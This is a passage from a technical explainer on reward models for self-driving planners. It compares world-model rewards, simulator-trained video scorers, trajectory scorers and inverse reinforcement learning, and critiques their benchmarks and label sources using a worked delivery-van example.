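M is the number of predictions, D_m is one of them and μ is their mean. The average runs over all the numbers in the compressed video. If five predictions of one such number are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, their variance is 0.147 and the reward from that number alone is 0.86. If all five are close to 0.5, the reward is nearly 1.

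Unlike VIPER, this reward never uses what happened after the action. It can score a plan before anyone drives it, but it would score a smooth pass the same as an identical one that ended in a collision with a car pulling out of a driveway.

Gao and colleagues tested the reward on 1,500 cases from Waymo's driving dataset, which Vista had not trained on. They shifted the human driver's path by various amounts, and the average reward fell as the shifts grew. The reward also averaged 0.892 when they used the driver's real command, such as turning left, and 0.878 when they used a random one. These results show that the reward is sensitive to departures from what the driver did. However, the tests count every departure as worse driving, as do measurements of distance from the human path.

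Pulling out around the van can score badly whether or not it is a good move, because some of the five predictions may show an empty road beyond the van and others an approaching car, which raises the variance. Driving into the back of the van might not raise it. All five predictions could show the same doors filling the picture. They could also all show the car missing the van, because the training videos contain few crashes. *AD-R1* (2025) describes this tendency as an optimistic bias, in which world models trained only on safe driving generate safe futures for unsafe plans, and those plans then earn high rewards.

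*RELACS*, a 2025 poster by Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues about a rival method, shows the effect in three example clips. Vista's reward was 0.84 for a crash and 0.77 for a safe drive through a scene that was hard to predict. VIPER's rewards, converted from logarithms to a positive scale, were 0.36 for the crash and 0.22 for the safe drive. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that a crash can score higher than a safe drive, but not how often this happens.

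### Learning penalties in a simulator

Recordings of good drivers contain little bad driving to learn from. Simulators can supply it safely and detect exactly when the car hits something. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, also calculates an infraction score that falls when the car breaks the simulator's rules.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used that score to train a reward model called Video2Reward. For the bad examples, a competent program drove for one second, then another routine took over for the next four. That routine might turn slightly or sharply, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and apply full throttle behind another vehicle. The researchers collected 88,000 clips, about half of them hazardous, and trained Video2Reward on a random 35,000.

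The model has two parts. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, turns each frame into numerical features. The researchers froze it, so training on CARLA didn't change those features. A small second network combines the features across the picture and over time, and is trained to predict the infraction score, a single number that penalises collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. Because DINOv2's features also work on real photographs, Yang and colleagues expected the model to transfer to real roads.

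Video2Reward can only score video, so to judge a plan, the researchers first use their world model, ReSim, to generate four seconds of video in which the car follows it. This takes two minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor, far too slow for a moving car. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating video by having a vision-language model score the planned path directly from an image.

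In one test, Yang and colleagues paired expert trajectories with trajectories taken at random from other scenes, and checked whether the reward model scored the expert's higher. Using 250 pairs, they found that their method did better than the alternatives, both in CARLA and on real scenes from NAVSIM. They assumed the random trajectories were worse without having anyone judge them. Many would be easy to reject, such as a left turn from a junction applied to the street with the van.

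In another test, closer to a real choice, Yang and colleagues picked 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners, Transfuser and LTF, succeeded under PDMS and the other failed. They then used different rewards to decide which planner's path to follow.

| How the path was chosen | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two planners | 66.8 |
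| Video2Reward, with a world model that saw no simulated driving | 69.7 |
| Video2Reward, with the full ReSim model | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice, made with PDMS itself | 94.2 |

Choosing by coin flip would score about 47.5. Video2Reward closed 57% of the gap between that and a perfect choice, and Vista's reward closed 25%, less than averaging the planners did. Video2Reward trained on CARLA clips in both cases, so the extra 4.4 points from simulated driving came from the world model, which is better at depicting cars leaving the road when its training data includes examples of it.

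The result is good evidence that a reward learned in simulation can help tell passing plans from failing ones in real scenes. It provides little evidence about preferences, because PDMS determined which plan was right, and every scene had one plan that failed.

Any error in the generated video also carries over into the reward. Yang and colleagues show a video generated by ReSim in which the car passes through a low wall, leaving no visible collision to penalise. In other examples, hidden objects change inconsistently.

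Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, identify a less obvious error. They used CARLA to replay the same few seconds with a different action, which gave them the true outcome to compare with generated video. Two world models of different types failed to match it. In one case, a red car came out of a side street in the original recording and in the replay, but not in the generated video. The world model had received only frames from before the car appeared.

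This matters most when someone uses a reward to review a recorded drive. Suppose the driver waited behind the van and a bus then came the other way. A world model given only the start of the recording might generate a clear road when simulating pulling out, and the reward would then score the driver's wait as a mistake. A planner in a moving car, however, has to decide before anyone knows whether a bus is coming.

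### What RELACS predicts

RELACS also learns from CARLA. Çakar and colleagues built a dataset called COCA (Counterfactual CARLA), in which the car sometimes follows an expert and sometimes goes left, right or straight when it shouldn't, or fails to brake. The model therefore trains on video of mistakes and their consequences.

A network from NVIDIA's Cosmos project compresses each clip, and a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences, makes four kinds of prediction from the result. Slides from a talk by one of the poster's authors, Güney, Hamdan and colleagues, in *ETA*, explain them:

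- *Distance covered* is how far the car travelled. CARLA normally uses the share of a route that the car completed, but a clip doesn't show where the route ends.
- The *infraction penalty* starts at 1 and falls with each rule that the car breaks.
- The *state value* is a score for the current situation. In reinforcement learning, the term means the total reward to expect from that point on. A plot in the slides has it detecting a crash earlier than the infraction penalty does.
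- *Subtasks* identify the type of infraction, such as a collision with a vehicle.

The infraction penalty multiplies a fixed coefficient for every infraction:

$$\text{IP} = \prod_j c_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here n is the number of infractions of type j, and c is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
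| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that runs a red light and hits another vehicle gets 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Çakar and colleagues report most of their results as a single score for each clip, but do not specify how they derive that score from the four outputs.

On simulated test clips, the score rose steadily with the true one. The rewards from Vista and VIPER barely changed.

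| True score | RELACS | Vista | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

RELACS scored the worst driving too high, giving it an average of 0.37 when the true score was at most 0.2, but it still ordered the driving well. The comparison heavily favours RELACS because it was trained on the same simulator and on scores of this kind, while neither of the other methods learns from penalties.

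### From simulation to real crashes

The more informative test used real videos from YouTube, in three categories: expert driving, near-crashes and crashes.

| Clips | RELACS | Vista | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driving, mean | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Near-crash, mean | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Crash, mean | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) | 0.66 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 0.55 | 0.12 | −0.20 |

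Gao and colleagues left Vista's reward unscaled and point out that rescaling would widen the gaps between its means, so the small gaps are not a fair criticism on their own. But rescaling can't change the order of the clips, and Vista's order was only weakly related to the labels. VIPER's order had a slight negative correlation with them.

A rank correlation of 0.66 is also better than it looks, because many clips tie when there are only three labels, and even a reward that separated the categories perfectly would score below 1. If the categories were the same size, the maximum would be about 0.94. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because it is based on how many pairs of clips are in the right order. Assuming equal categories and the usual correction for ties, a τ of 0.55 means that RELACS correctly ordered about 84% of pairs with different labels, compared with 57% for Vista and 38% for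 VIPER. Guessing would give 50%. The poster doesn't give the number of clips, so it is hard to tell how precise these results are.

This is good evidence that a model trained on simulated mistakes can recognise real crashes. The score also dropped from 0.92 to 0.82 for near-crashes. The infraction penalty applies to collisions, not close calls, so a perfect model of it wouldn't lower the score when a car narrowly missed another. The model may be responding to danger or mistaking some near misses for collisions, and mean scores can't show which.

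However, the clips' categories describe what happened on the road better than how well the driver drove. A careful driver can be hit by someone who runs a red light, and a near-crash may end well because the driver braked skilfully. The crash clips may also differ from the expert clips in camera quality or location, so the model needs separate tests for reliance on visual shortcuts.

The pairs behind the rank correlation come from different scenes, so the test doesn't measure how RELACS would rank passing a van wide, squeezing past it and waiting behind it. RELACS does have an advantage over a reward from maximum-entropy IRL because its penalties put all scenes on one scale, so a crash in one street can be meaningfully compared with good driving in another.

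Çakar and colleagues also ran RELACS on nuScenes, which consists largely of ordinary human driving. Its mean score was 0.92, against 0.87 for Vista and 0.32 for VIPER. The high average suggests that real footage alone doesn't trigger penalties, but it doesn't show that RELACS distinguishes good driving from bad, since a function that gave every clip 0.92 would have the same average.

*DriveMind* (2025), a reward built partly on a vision-language model, has a similar weakness in its transfer test. The test compares the reward's spread on 10,000 real dash-cam frames with its spread in CARLA. The two could match exactly even if the worst real frames got the highest scores. Ranking clips with known labels, as Çakar and colleagues did with the YouTube videos, is a much stronger test.

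Two further comparisons used edited versions of real NAVSIM clips. In the first, the researchers rendered the scene again as if the car had driven slower or faster. The average predicted distance was 0.19 for the slower clips, 0.29 for the originals and 0.38 for the faster ones. Both altered versions were rendered, so rendering alone would not explain why one scored below the original and the other above it. RELACS evidently picks up speed from video, but distance covered does not measure whether the faster drive was better.

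In the second comparison, the state value averaged 0.79 for real clips and 0.61 for rendered ones. The poster labels the clips only as real and rendered, but the slides show that the rendered car had also left its route. The lower score could come from the wrong route, flaws in the rendered images, or both. Rendering the car on its original route would have separated these effects, but neither the poster nor the slides include that test.

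Güney and colleagues list as remaining problems that some types of crash are much rarer than others in the data and that infractions occupy only a small part of each recording. They leave real-time planners that use the reward to future work.

### What the simulator counts as good

RELACS and Video2Reward both learn to reproduce a rule score, so even a perfect copy would reproduce the score's oddities. For example, under the coefficients in the slides, hitting one pedestrian gives an infraction penalty of 0.50, while running two red lights without hitting anyone gives 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which is slightly worse.

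The infraction penalty doesn't distinguish between waiting at the van, passing wide and squeezing past, because none of them breaks any of the five rules and each gets 1.00. Distance covered separates waiting from the other two, but not squeezing past from passing wide if the car travels equally far in both. The state value might favour the wider gap if narrow gaps often led to collisions in the training data, but the published comparisons don't test this.

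Rules can also fail to penalise plainly bad driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that simulated cars learned to get round red lights by using the oncoming lane. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car that went round it received no penalty. A reward model trained on labels from that rule would learn that the manoeuvre is acceptable, even if the red light was clearly visible in the video.

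Human judgements could replace the rules as the training target. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) tried this on a small scale in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, using a simulator with a front-facing camera. A person drove and deliberately made controlled mistakes, such as swerving without leaving the road, while a critic scored the steering from −1 to 1. The researchers used the scores to train a steering policy directly and tested it only on lane following. A critic using the same scale could still give the wide pass 0.8 and the squeeze −0.5, although neither car touches anything.

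## Scoring a planned path from camera images

A clip of a car passing the van shows whether the pass went well, but a planner has to choose a path before any such clip exists. *Trajectory scorers* take camera images up to the present and a candidate path, given as a list of positions, and output a score for the path without generating video of what would happen.

### What the images leave out

A planned path is measured in metres, but an image is made of pixels, so the model has to estimate how far away the van is to tell whether the path runs into it. One image isn't enough to determine that distance, because a small van nearby can look the same as a large one further off. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) notes that tilting the camera by 2°, as can happen when a car brakes, can change distance estimates by more than 10% at typical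 following distances. Suppose the van's rear doors are 20 m ahead of the car's front bumper and the plan stops the car after 18.5 m. If the model estimates that the doors are only 18 m away, it will mistake a safe stop for a collision.

*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) replaced parts of a single-camera detector's output with the true values in simulated scenes and found that depth was the biggest source of error. General-purpose vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, also struggle to judge distance. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 0.46 out of 1 for estimating distances in indoor scenes, and the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored zero. Stronger models are much better, but *Seeking in Space* (2026) found that 20 of 23 models typically underestimated distances. Neither VLM test involved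 driving, and a scorer trained on images from one car might do better because the camera's position on the car is nearly constant.

The images also don't show what will happen over the next four seconds. Pulling out is safe only if the oncoming lane stays clear, and each recorded scene contains only one future. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) notes that this makes training difficult, because every candidate path needs its own predicted future. Its scorer predicts a future overhead view of the scene for each candidate. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead builds one shared store of information about the future, which the scorer uses for every candidate.

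Other scorers learn about the future only through their labels. *NAVSIM* labels a path by simulating it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose that in three of ten scenes that look like the one at the van, a car comes round the bend and the pass ends in a crash. With the usual training loss, the best prediction for the no-collision check is then 0.7, which accounts for traffic that isn't visible in the images.

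However, recorded traffic can't brake or make room, so a pass can be labeled a crash even when an oncoming driver would easily have accommodated it. Cao and colleagues addressed this in the benchmark's later version by letting other vehicles react.

### Inside a trajectory scorer

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a compact example with about 40 million parameters. It uses four cameras, facing forward, front-left, front-right and backward.

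An image encoder first turns each picture into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers. The encoder is a small version of DINOv2, the image network that Video2Reward also uses. It would normally produce about 4,000 tokens per camera, which is a lot to process for every candidate path. Kirby and colleagues add 16 tokens per camera that gather information from the rest, and pass on only those 16. This reduces the whole scene from about 16,000 tokens to 64, and the planner's average PDMS on validation scenes fell only slightly, from 90.2 to 90.0.

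The next part generates 64 candidate paths from the scene tokens, the car's motion and the navigation command. During training, only the candidate closest to the human driver's path is adjusted towards it. This lets the others differ, so one can go round the van while another waits. The PDMS was 80.1 with one candidate and 90.0 with either 64 or 128.

Other scorers choose from a fixed list. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* uses a list of 16,384 paths, made by grouping similar paths from recorded driving. *SparseDriveV2* combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles into 262,144 candidates, and discards most shapes and speeds before it scores any full combination. Longer lists help. In tests of an earlier scorer, Hydra-MDP, going from 1,024 paths to 16,384 raised the EPDMS from 85.0 to 87.4.

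To score a path, DrivoR converts its coordinates into another list of numbers and uses *attention* to gather relevant information from the scene tokens. In its basic form, attention works like this:

$$c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q_i comes from path i, k_j and v_j come from scene token j, and d is the dimension of q_i. The better q_i matches k_j, the more v_j contributes to c_i, the summary for path i. The summary can therefore include information about the oncoming lane for a path that pulls out and about the van for a path that waits.

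Kirby and colleagues saw this kind of difference in DrivoR. When proposing paths, DrivoR relied mainly on the front camera, even for left turns. When scoring them, it used the left or rear camera more for some paths, depending on how sharply they turned or whether they risked a collision. Using one network for both tasks lowered the PDMS from 90.0 to 84.7.

Six small networks then score each path from its summary, one for each of the five PDMS checks and one for driving direction. They learn to predict the results of the rule-based checks. When Kirby and colleagues trained DrivoR to predict only the overall score, the PDMS fell to 88.2.

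Separate scores also let a developer change the weights without retraining. Here are some invented predictions for the van, with totals from the PDMS formula:

| Path | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Total, usual weights | Total, progress weight cut from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

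The wide pass scores higher with the usual weights, while waiting scores higher with the others. Kirby and colleagues changed the weights to make a more cautious version of DrivoR, which did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. The training doesn't show which weights people would prefer, so someone still has to choose them.

### Scoring higher than the human driver

Choosing among candidate paths is now harder than producing a good one. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar planner called DriveSTA. In its simpler form, the best of the 64 candidates in each scene had an average PDMS of 99.8, but the one the scorer picked averaged 94.8. The chosen path scored zero in 1.9% of scenes.

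The images affect which path the scorer chooses. In a fuller version of DriveSTA, hiding the recent video from the scorer lowered the PDMS of the chosen paths by 3.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the set of candidate paths. Some of that drop may come from giving the network an input unlike its training data.

With extra simulated training scenes, DrivoR scored 94.6 on the NAVSIM test scenes and DriveSTA scored 95.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The human drivers had perfect or nearly perfect marks on everything except progress, where they averaged 87.5 against DriveSTA's 93.4, so DriveSTA's higher overall score doesn't mean that people would prefer its driving.

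Rao and colleagues also searched for alternatives to the human's path in the training scenes. In 55% of the scenes where they found suitable ones, at least one scored higher than the human's path. When the human's path scored below 95, it almost always lost points only on progress. A driver who slows beside the van in case the courier steps out would lose points the same way. If the courier stays on the pavement in most recordings, a scorer trained on these labels learns to rank a faster path first.

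### IRL-VLA's "reward world model"

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, trained a planner using what they call a reward world model. They say that they built it through inverse reinforcement learning, and that it models the reward directly from real-world demonstrations. That suggests a reward inferred from drivers' choices, as in maximum-entropy IRL. But the training procedure they describe works differently:

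1. They collect candidate paths. Some are the planner's own outputs, including unfinished ones, and others are typical paths from grouping human driving into between 32 and 8,192 clusters. They also start the car from several different positions in each scene.
2. They run the NAVSIM simulator on each path to get eight of the nine EPDMS checks. They leave out the consistency check (EC) because it needs two simulations per scene.
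3. They train a network to predict those eight results from the camera images and the path.

The paper writes the training loss as

$$L = \sum_i \sum_m w_m \left\| \hat{r}^{\,i}_m - r^{\,i}_m \right\|$$

where r̂ is the predicted result of check m for path i, r is the simulator's result, and w is the weight of the check. Nothing in this loss rewards the model for ranking the human's path above the alternatives. If a human path fails a check, it gets the same low label as any other path that fails. Human driving contributes only the shapes of some candidates.

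The network therefore learns from rule scores through ordinary supervised learning, as DrivoR does. "World model" is also a loose description, because the network outputs eight scores and doesn't predict how the scene will look.

The paper computes the final reward as a weighted sum of the eight predictions, whereas EPDMS multiplies by the collision, drivable-area, direction and traffic-light checks. The paper says its weights follow EPDMS, but EPDMS has no weights for those four checks. If each had a weight of 5, the eight weights would add up to 34. A path that crashed, failing only the collision and time-to-collision checks, would then get a reward of 24/34 = 0.71 but an EPDMS of zero.

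Jiang and colleagues then used the reward to improve a planner that had learned by imitation. Its EPDMS rose only from 74.4 to 74.9. Its progress score rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while its no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and its drivable-area score from 92.4 to 91.3. A summed reward, in which progress can make up for crashes, would encourage this tradeoff, but they don't test whether the sum was the cause. They also don't report how accurately the reward model predicts the simulator's scores, so the planner's results are the only evidence of the reward model's quality.

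### DriveReward's design

*DriveReward*, from Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses a small VLM as the scorer. The model has 1 billion parameters and starts from an existing VLM called InternVL3-1B. Its inputs are:

- the image from the front camera
- the car's speed and acceleration
- a navigation command, such as "turn left"
- the candidate path, written as a list of positions

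A single image can't show how fast an oncoming car is moving. The paper's description of the model mentions only the current image, but its sample data shows three successive frames, so it is unclear how much information about motion the model receives.

The model writes an explanation of how the path fits the scene and then gives its scores as text. It also produces a set of numbers meant to represent the scene's geometry. A small adapter network, A, converts these into the format used by VGGT, a pretrained network that represents the 3D structure of a scene, and training penalises the difference:

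$$L_{\text{geo}} = \left\| A(f_{\text{geo}}) - f_{\text{VGGT}} \right\|_2^2$$

This is meant to teach the model about distances and road edges without 3D labels.

The training scenes come from NAVSIM. Chen and colleagues judge several paths in each scene to include failures as well as good driving. One is the path that the human drove. They choose others from a bank of stored paths to suit the car's current motion. A stored path from a bend, for example, would take the car off the straight street with the van. The rest come from planners, which make different mistakes from people.

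Each path gets seven scores. Five are the PDMS checks. The other two are *command following*, which is meant to catch a car that drives safely but goes the wrong way, and *legality*, which covers red lights and solid lines.

The model first trains on about 800,000 questions and answers about driving from ten datasets. It then trains on the scored paths. The paper gives the number of these paths as 200,000 in one place and 300,000 in another.

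### The benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 random samples from NAVSIM's test set. They evaluated five of the seven scores, omitting time to collision because they consider the collision check an adequate substitute, and comfort because nearly every path gets full marks.

The table's middle columns show how often each model's answer matched the label. The last column shows the average error in progress, which ranges from 0 to 1.

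| Model | Parameters | Safety (collisions) | Drivable area | Command following | Legality | Progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveReward | 1B | 80.6% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 0.23 |
| InternVL3, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 1B | 72.2% | 75.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 0.34 |
| InternVL3, untuned | 8B | 64.2% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 69.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, untuned | 8B | 58.8% | 62.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 0.55 |
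| Qwen3.5, untuned | 4B | 59.9% | 61.5% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 0.60 |

DriveReward did better than much larger models that had no training on these labels. Chen and colleagues write that larger untuned models were consistently more accurate, but the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored higher than the 8-billion version on safety and drivable area. The results table includes no proprietary models and none above 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

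The written explanations seem to matter most. Without them, safety accuracy fell to 71.3%, close to the fine-tuned baseline. Removing the geometry component lowered it only to 79.0%, and skipping the first training stage lowered it to 80.5%.

The two highest accuracies are less impressive than they look. Illegal paths are rare in the training data. If they also make up 3% of the test samples, a model that calls every path legal would be right 97% of the time. Accuracy on command following was 100% even without the explanations, so the wrong answers may be easy to spot, perhaps from the command and the path's coordinates alone.

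The model is least accurate on collisions and drivable area, which matter most for the total because they are multipliers in PDMS. It gets collisions wrong for 19.4% of paths and drivable area wrong for 18.8%, so at least one of the two is wrong for between 19% and 38% of paths, depending on how much the errors overlap. One such error can reduce a good path's total to zero or give a high total to a path that should get zero.

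### Tracing each label to its source

All these accuracies measure agreement with labels, which come from three sources:

| Score | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort | Geometric rules in the NAVSIM simulator |
| Progress | The same simulator, compared with a rule-based planner |
| Command following | Sideways distance between the end of the path and the end of the human's path |
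| Legality | The judgement of another VLM, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |

Command following is 1 if the sideways distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues don't give the threshold. About 30% of the paths in their dataset get 0.

This rule can give the wrong result for the choices at the van. Suppose the recorded driver waited in the centre of the lane. With the widths used earlier, a car squeezing past with a 20 cm gap is 1.4 m to the side of that position, and a car leaving a 1 m gap is 2.2 m to the side. If both are still alongside the van when the path ends, a 2 m threshold would count only the closer pass as obeying an instruction to go straight on, although both obey it.

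For legality, Qwen3.5 gives 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The definition makes no exception for passing a stopped vehicle, so crossing a solid line to pass one would get 0.5. To help Qwen3.5 label paths, Chen and colleagues draw each path on the image and mark any collision or departure from the road. They argue that using exact rules to produce these marks ensures high-quality labels. But the marks don't show red lights or solid lines, which the legality score depends on. The paper reports no comparison of the legality labels with human judgements.

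Qwen3.5 also writes the explanations that DriveReward learns from. It receives the PDMS and command-following scores before it writes, so its text can give reasons for a score even when the rule that produced the score fits the scene poorly.

The marked images are only for labelling. DriveReward gets the original image, so its 80.6% for collisions shows that it can often predict the simulator's result from much less information. That is useful where no map or tracked objects are available, and Chen and colleagues used the model for reinforcement learning. Its 97.6% accuracy for legality means that this small VLM's labels usually match those of a larger one. But no driver or passenger judged the paths in the benchmark, so these results don't show whether drivers or passengers would agree with either model.

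### Why Chen and colleagues chose explicit scores

Chen and colleagues decided against learning from preferences alone. They argue that driving, unlike writing, has explicit and well-defined measures of quality, and that a reward based only on preference pairs can't evaluate a path fully. A pair shows which path is better, but not whether the other one was dangerous, illegal or just slow.

Their example of the alternative is a reward model by Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*. It scores predicted movements of all the road users on a map, without camera images, and trains on pairs of such scenes with this loss:

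$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(S_a) - R(S_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

S_a is the preferred scene and S_r the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 if their rewards are equal and falls to 0.13 if the preferred scene's reward is higher by 2. As in maximum-entropy IRL, only the difference between the rewards matters, so a pair of excellent paths and a pair of terrible ones can produce the same loss.

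The preferences in *Gen-Drive* were mostly labelled automatically too. Huang and colleagues first compared the paths and checked for collisions and driving off the road. If that didn't settle which path was better, OpenAI's VLM GPT-4o decided from a camera image and two overhead views. Any weakness in the resulting reward could therefore come from the labeller, so it would be weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

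The case for explicit scores is strongest for failures such as collisions, which a rule can clearly identify and a developer needs to understand. It is weaker for choices between acceptable paths. At the van, waiting and passing wide can both receive full scores for collisions and drivable area, so their ranking depends largely on the weight given to progress. Chen and colleagues also had to add two scores because PDMS did not account for wrong turns and traffic violations, which suggests that the measures are less complete than their argument requires. Preference pairs could help set the weights and reveal missing measures, while the separate scores would still show why a path failed.

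Researchers can check a VLM's judgements against people's. *VL-DPO* (2026) had a VLM choose among a planner's predicted paths and compared its choices with the paths the planner ranked highest. The VLM's choices were 7.8% closer on average to the path that human raters liked best, but scored only 0.96% higher on a measure based on the raters' judgements. *DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* (2026) test scoring methods more directly, on pairs of paths with human-checked preferences.

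## Training when the recorded driving is imperfect

A reward trained on rule-made labels inherits the mistakes in the rules. Training on recorded driving avoids those, but the recordings contain the drivers' own mistakes, plus errors in how the car measured and logged what happened. Five faults are common, and each distorts the reward differently:

| Fault | Example at the delivery van | Likely error in the reward |
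|---|---|---|
| Drivers make mistakes | A distracted driver squeezes past | Small gaps score too high |
| Drivers have different aims | One driver is late and another has a sleeping baby in the back | The reward fits an average that suits neither |
| The car misjudges positions | The log puts the van 40 cm from its true position | A wide pass looks like a squeeze |
| An event's timing misstates what went wrong | A safety driver takes over two seconds too late | The late correction counts as good driving |
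| The logs contain almost no failures | No recorded car ever hits the van | Nothing in the data shows how bad a collision is |

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

More recordings reduce the effect of random mistakes. Suppose drivers aim to leave 1 m beside the van but typically miss by about 20 cm in either direction. The average gap over 100 passes will usually be within 4 cm of 1 m, and over 10,000 passes within 4 mm. More recordings don't reduce the effect of a shared habit. If everyone drives 10 km/h over the limit, the average is still 10 km/h over after a million recordings, and a reward fitted to them scores speeding highest.

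Averaging drivers' different aims doesn't produce a useful reward. Suppose half the drivers on a street want to drive at 40 km/h and the other half at 60, and the reward is highest at one speed and falls with the square of the difference from it. Fitting this reward to both groups puts its peak at 50 km/h, a speed neither group wants. Fitting a separate reward to each group would solve this.

Even random measurement errors can bias training. Software often calculates acceleration from changes in position. If each position is off by a random 5 cm and the car logs ten positions a second, the calculated acceleration is typically off by about 12 m/s², more than twice the hardest braking that DriveIRL considers. Smoothing removes much of this noise, but the rest still makes skilled drivers look jerky. Because a comfort penalty counts jolts in either direction, the errors add up instead of cancelling,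 and training puts too little weight on comfort.

Labels can also be missing or misplaced. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive, a large dataset of simulated driving, labels parked vehicles in only two of its towns and misplaces the boxes around many pedestrians and traffic signs. When a parked van has no label, steering carefully around it looks like swerving for no reason.

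The shortage of failures comes from how people drive, so better sensors won't fix it. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) notes that recoveries from danger are also scarce in expert recordings, and that a path close to the expert's isn't necessarily safe. For example, a path 30 cm to the right of the expert's looks almost the same on a map, but may cause the car to hit the mirror of a van it is passing.

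The bad driving that does exist is also hard to find. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) tested a planner on NAVSIM scenes in which the recorded human drove poorly. Starting from the human's path, its method raised EPDMS by 10.8 points in those scenes, compared with 1.6 on the standard test set. The gains came partly from the checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Running a red light is clearly a fault, but the other two checks also penalise sensibly passing a van, so some of the "poor" human driving may have been fine.

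### When most drivers follow too closely

Suppose that on a busy road 80% of drivers leave a gap of 0.8 seconds behind the car in front, and 20% leave two seconds. At 72 km/h, these gaps are 16 m and 40 m. Suppose also that passengers would prefer the longer gap.

If these are the only two options, maximum-entropy IRL matches their frequencies, so the scores differ by

$$R(\text{short}) - R(\text{long}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39$$

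The short gap wrongly scores higher. Increasing the number of recordings from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of this difference from 0.25 to 0.025 but does not correct the ranking.

A reward trained on rankings can favour the long gap even if most of the traffic follows closely, as long as the judge sees some examples of both. If the judge compares pairs of drives and prefers the long gap in 90% of them, the long gap scores higher by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. But if the judge is also used to short gaps and prefers them in 60% of pairs, the short gap scores higher by 0.41. Ranking therefore replaces the assumption that most people drive well with the assumption that the judge can recognise good driving, which is often easier to satisfy.

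### Allowing for unreliable drivers

Maximum-entropy IRL already allows for some mistakes. When the model uses exp(βR), the rationality coefficient β controls how common they are, and at β = 0 the driver chooses at random. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough on average, and assuming as little else as possible. The further people fall short of the best option, the lower β is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the exponential model is robust to many kinds of error in its assumptions about behaviour, while a model of perfect choices isn't robust to any.

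However, β can't correct the tailgating habit, because the short gap scores higher for every positive β. The difference between the gaps' scores is 2.77 when β is 0.5 and 0.69 when β is 2.

Giving drivers different β values can help. If the careful 20% have a higher β than the rest, their choices count for more. In this example, the learned reward favours the long gap once their β is more than four times as high, because there are four tailgaters for each careful driver. But someone has to decide which drivers are reliable, and the recordings alone don't settle it. Giving the tailgaters the higher β would fit the same data and favour the short gap even more strongly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that estimating β requires a calibration task with a known reward. For drivers, this could be a test course where everyone agrees on the right choice.

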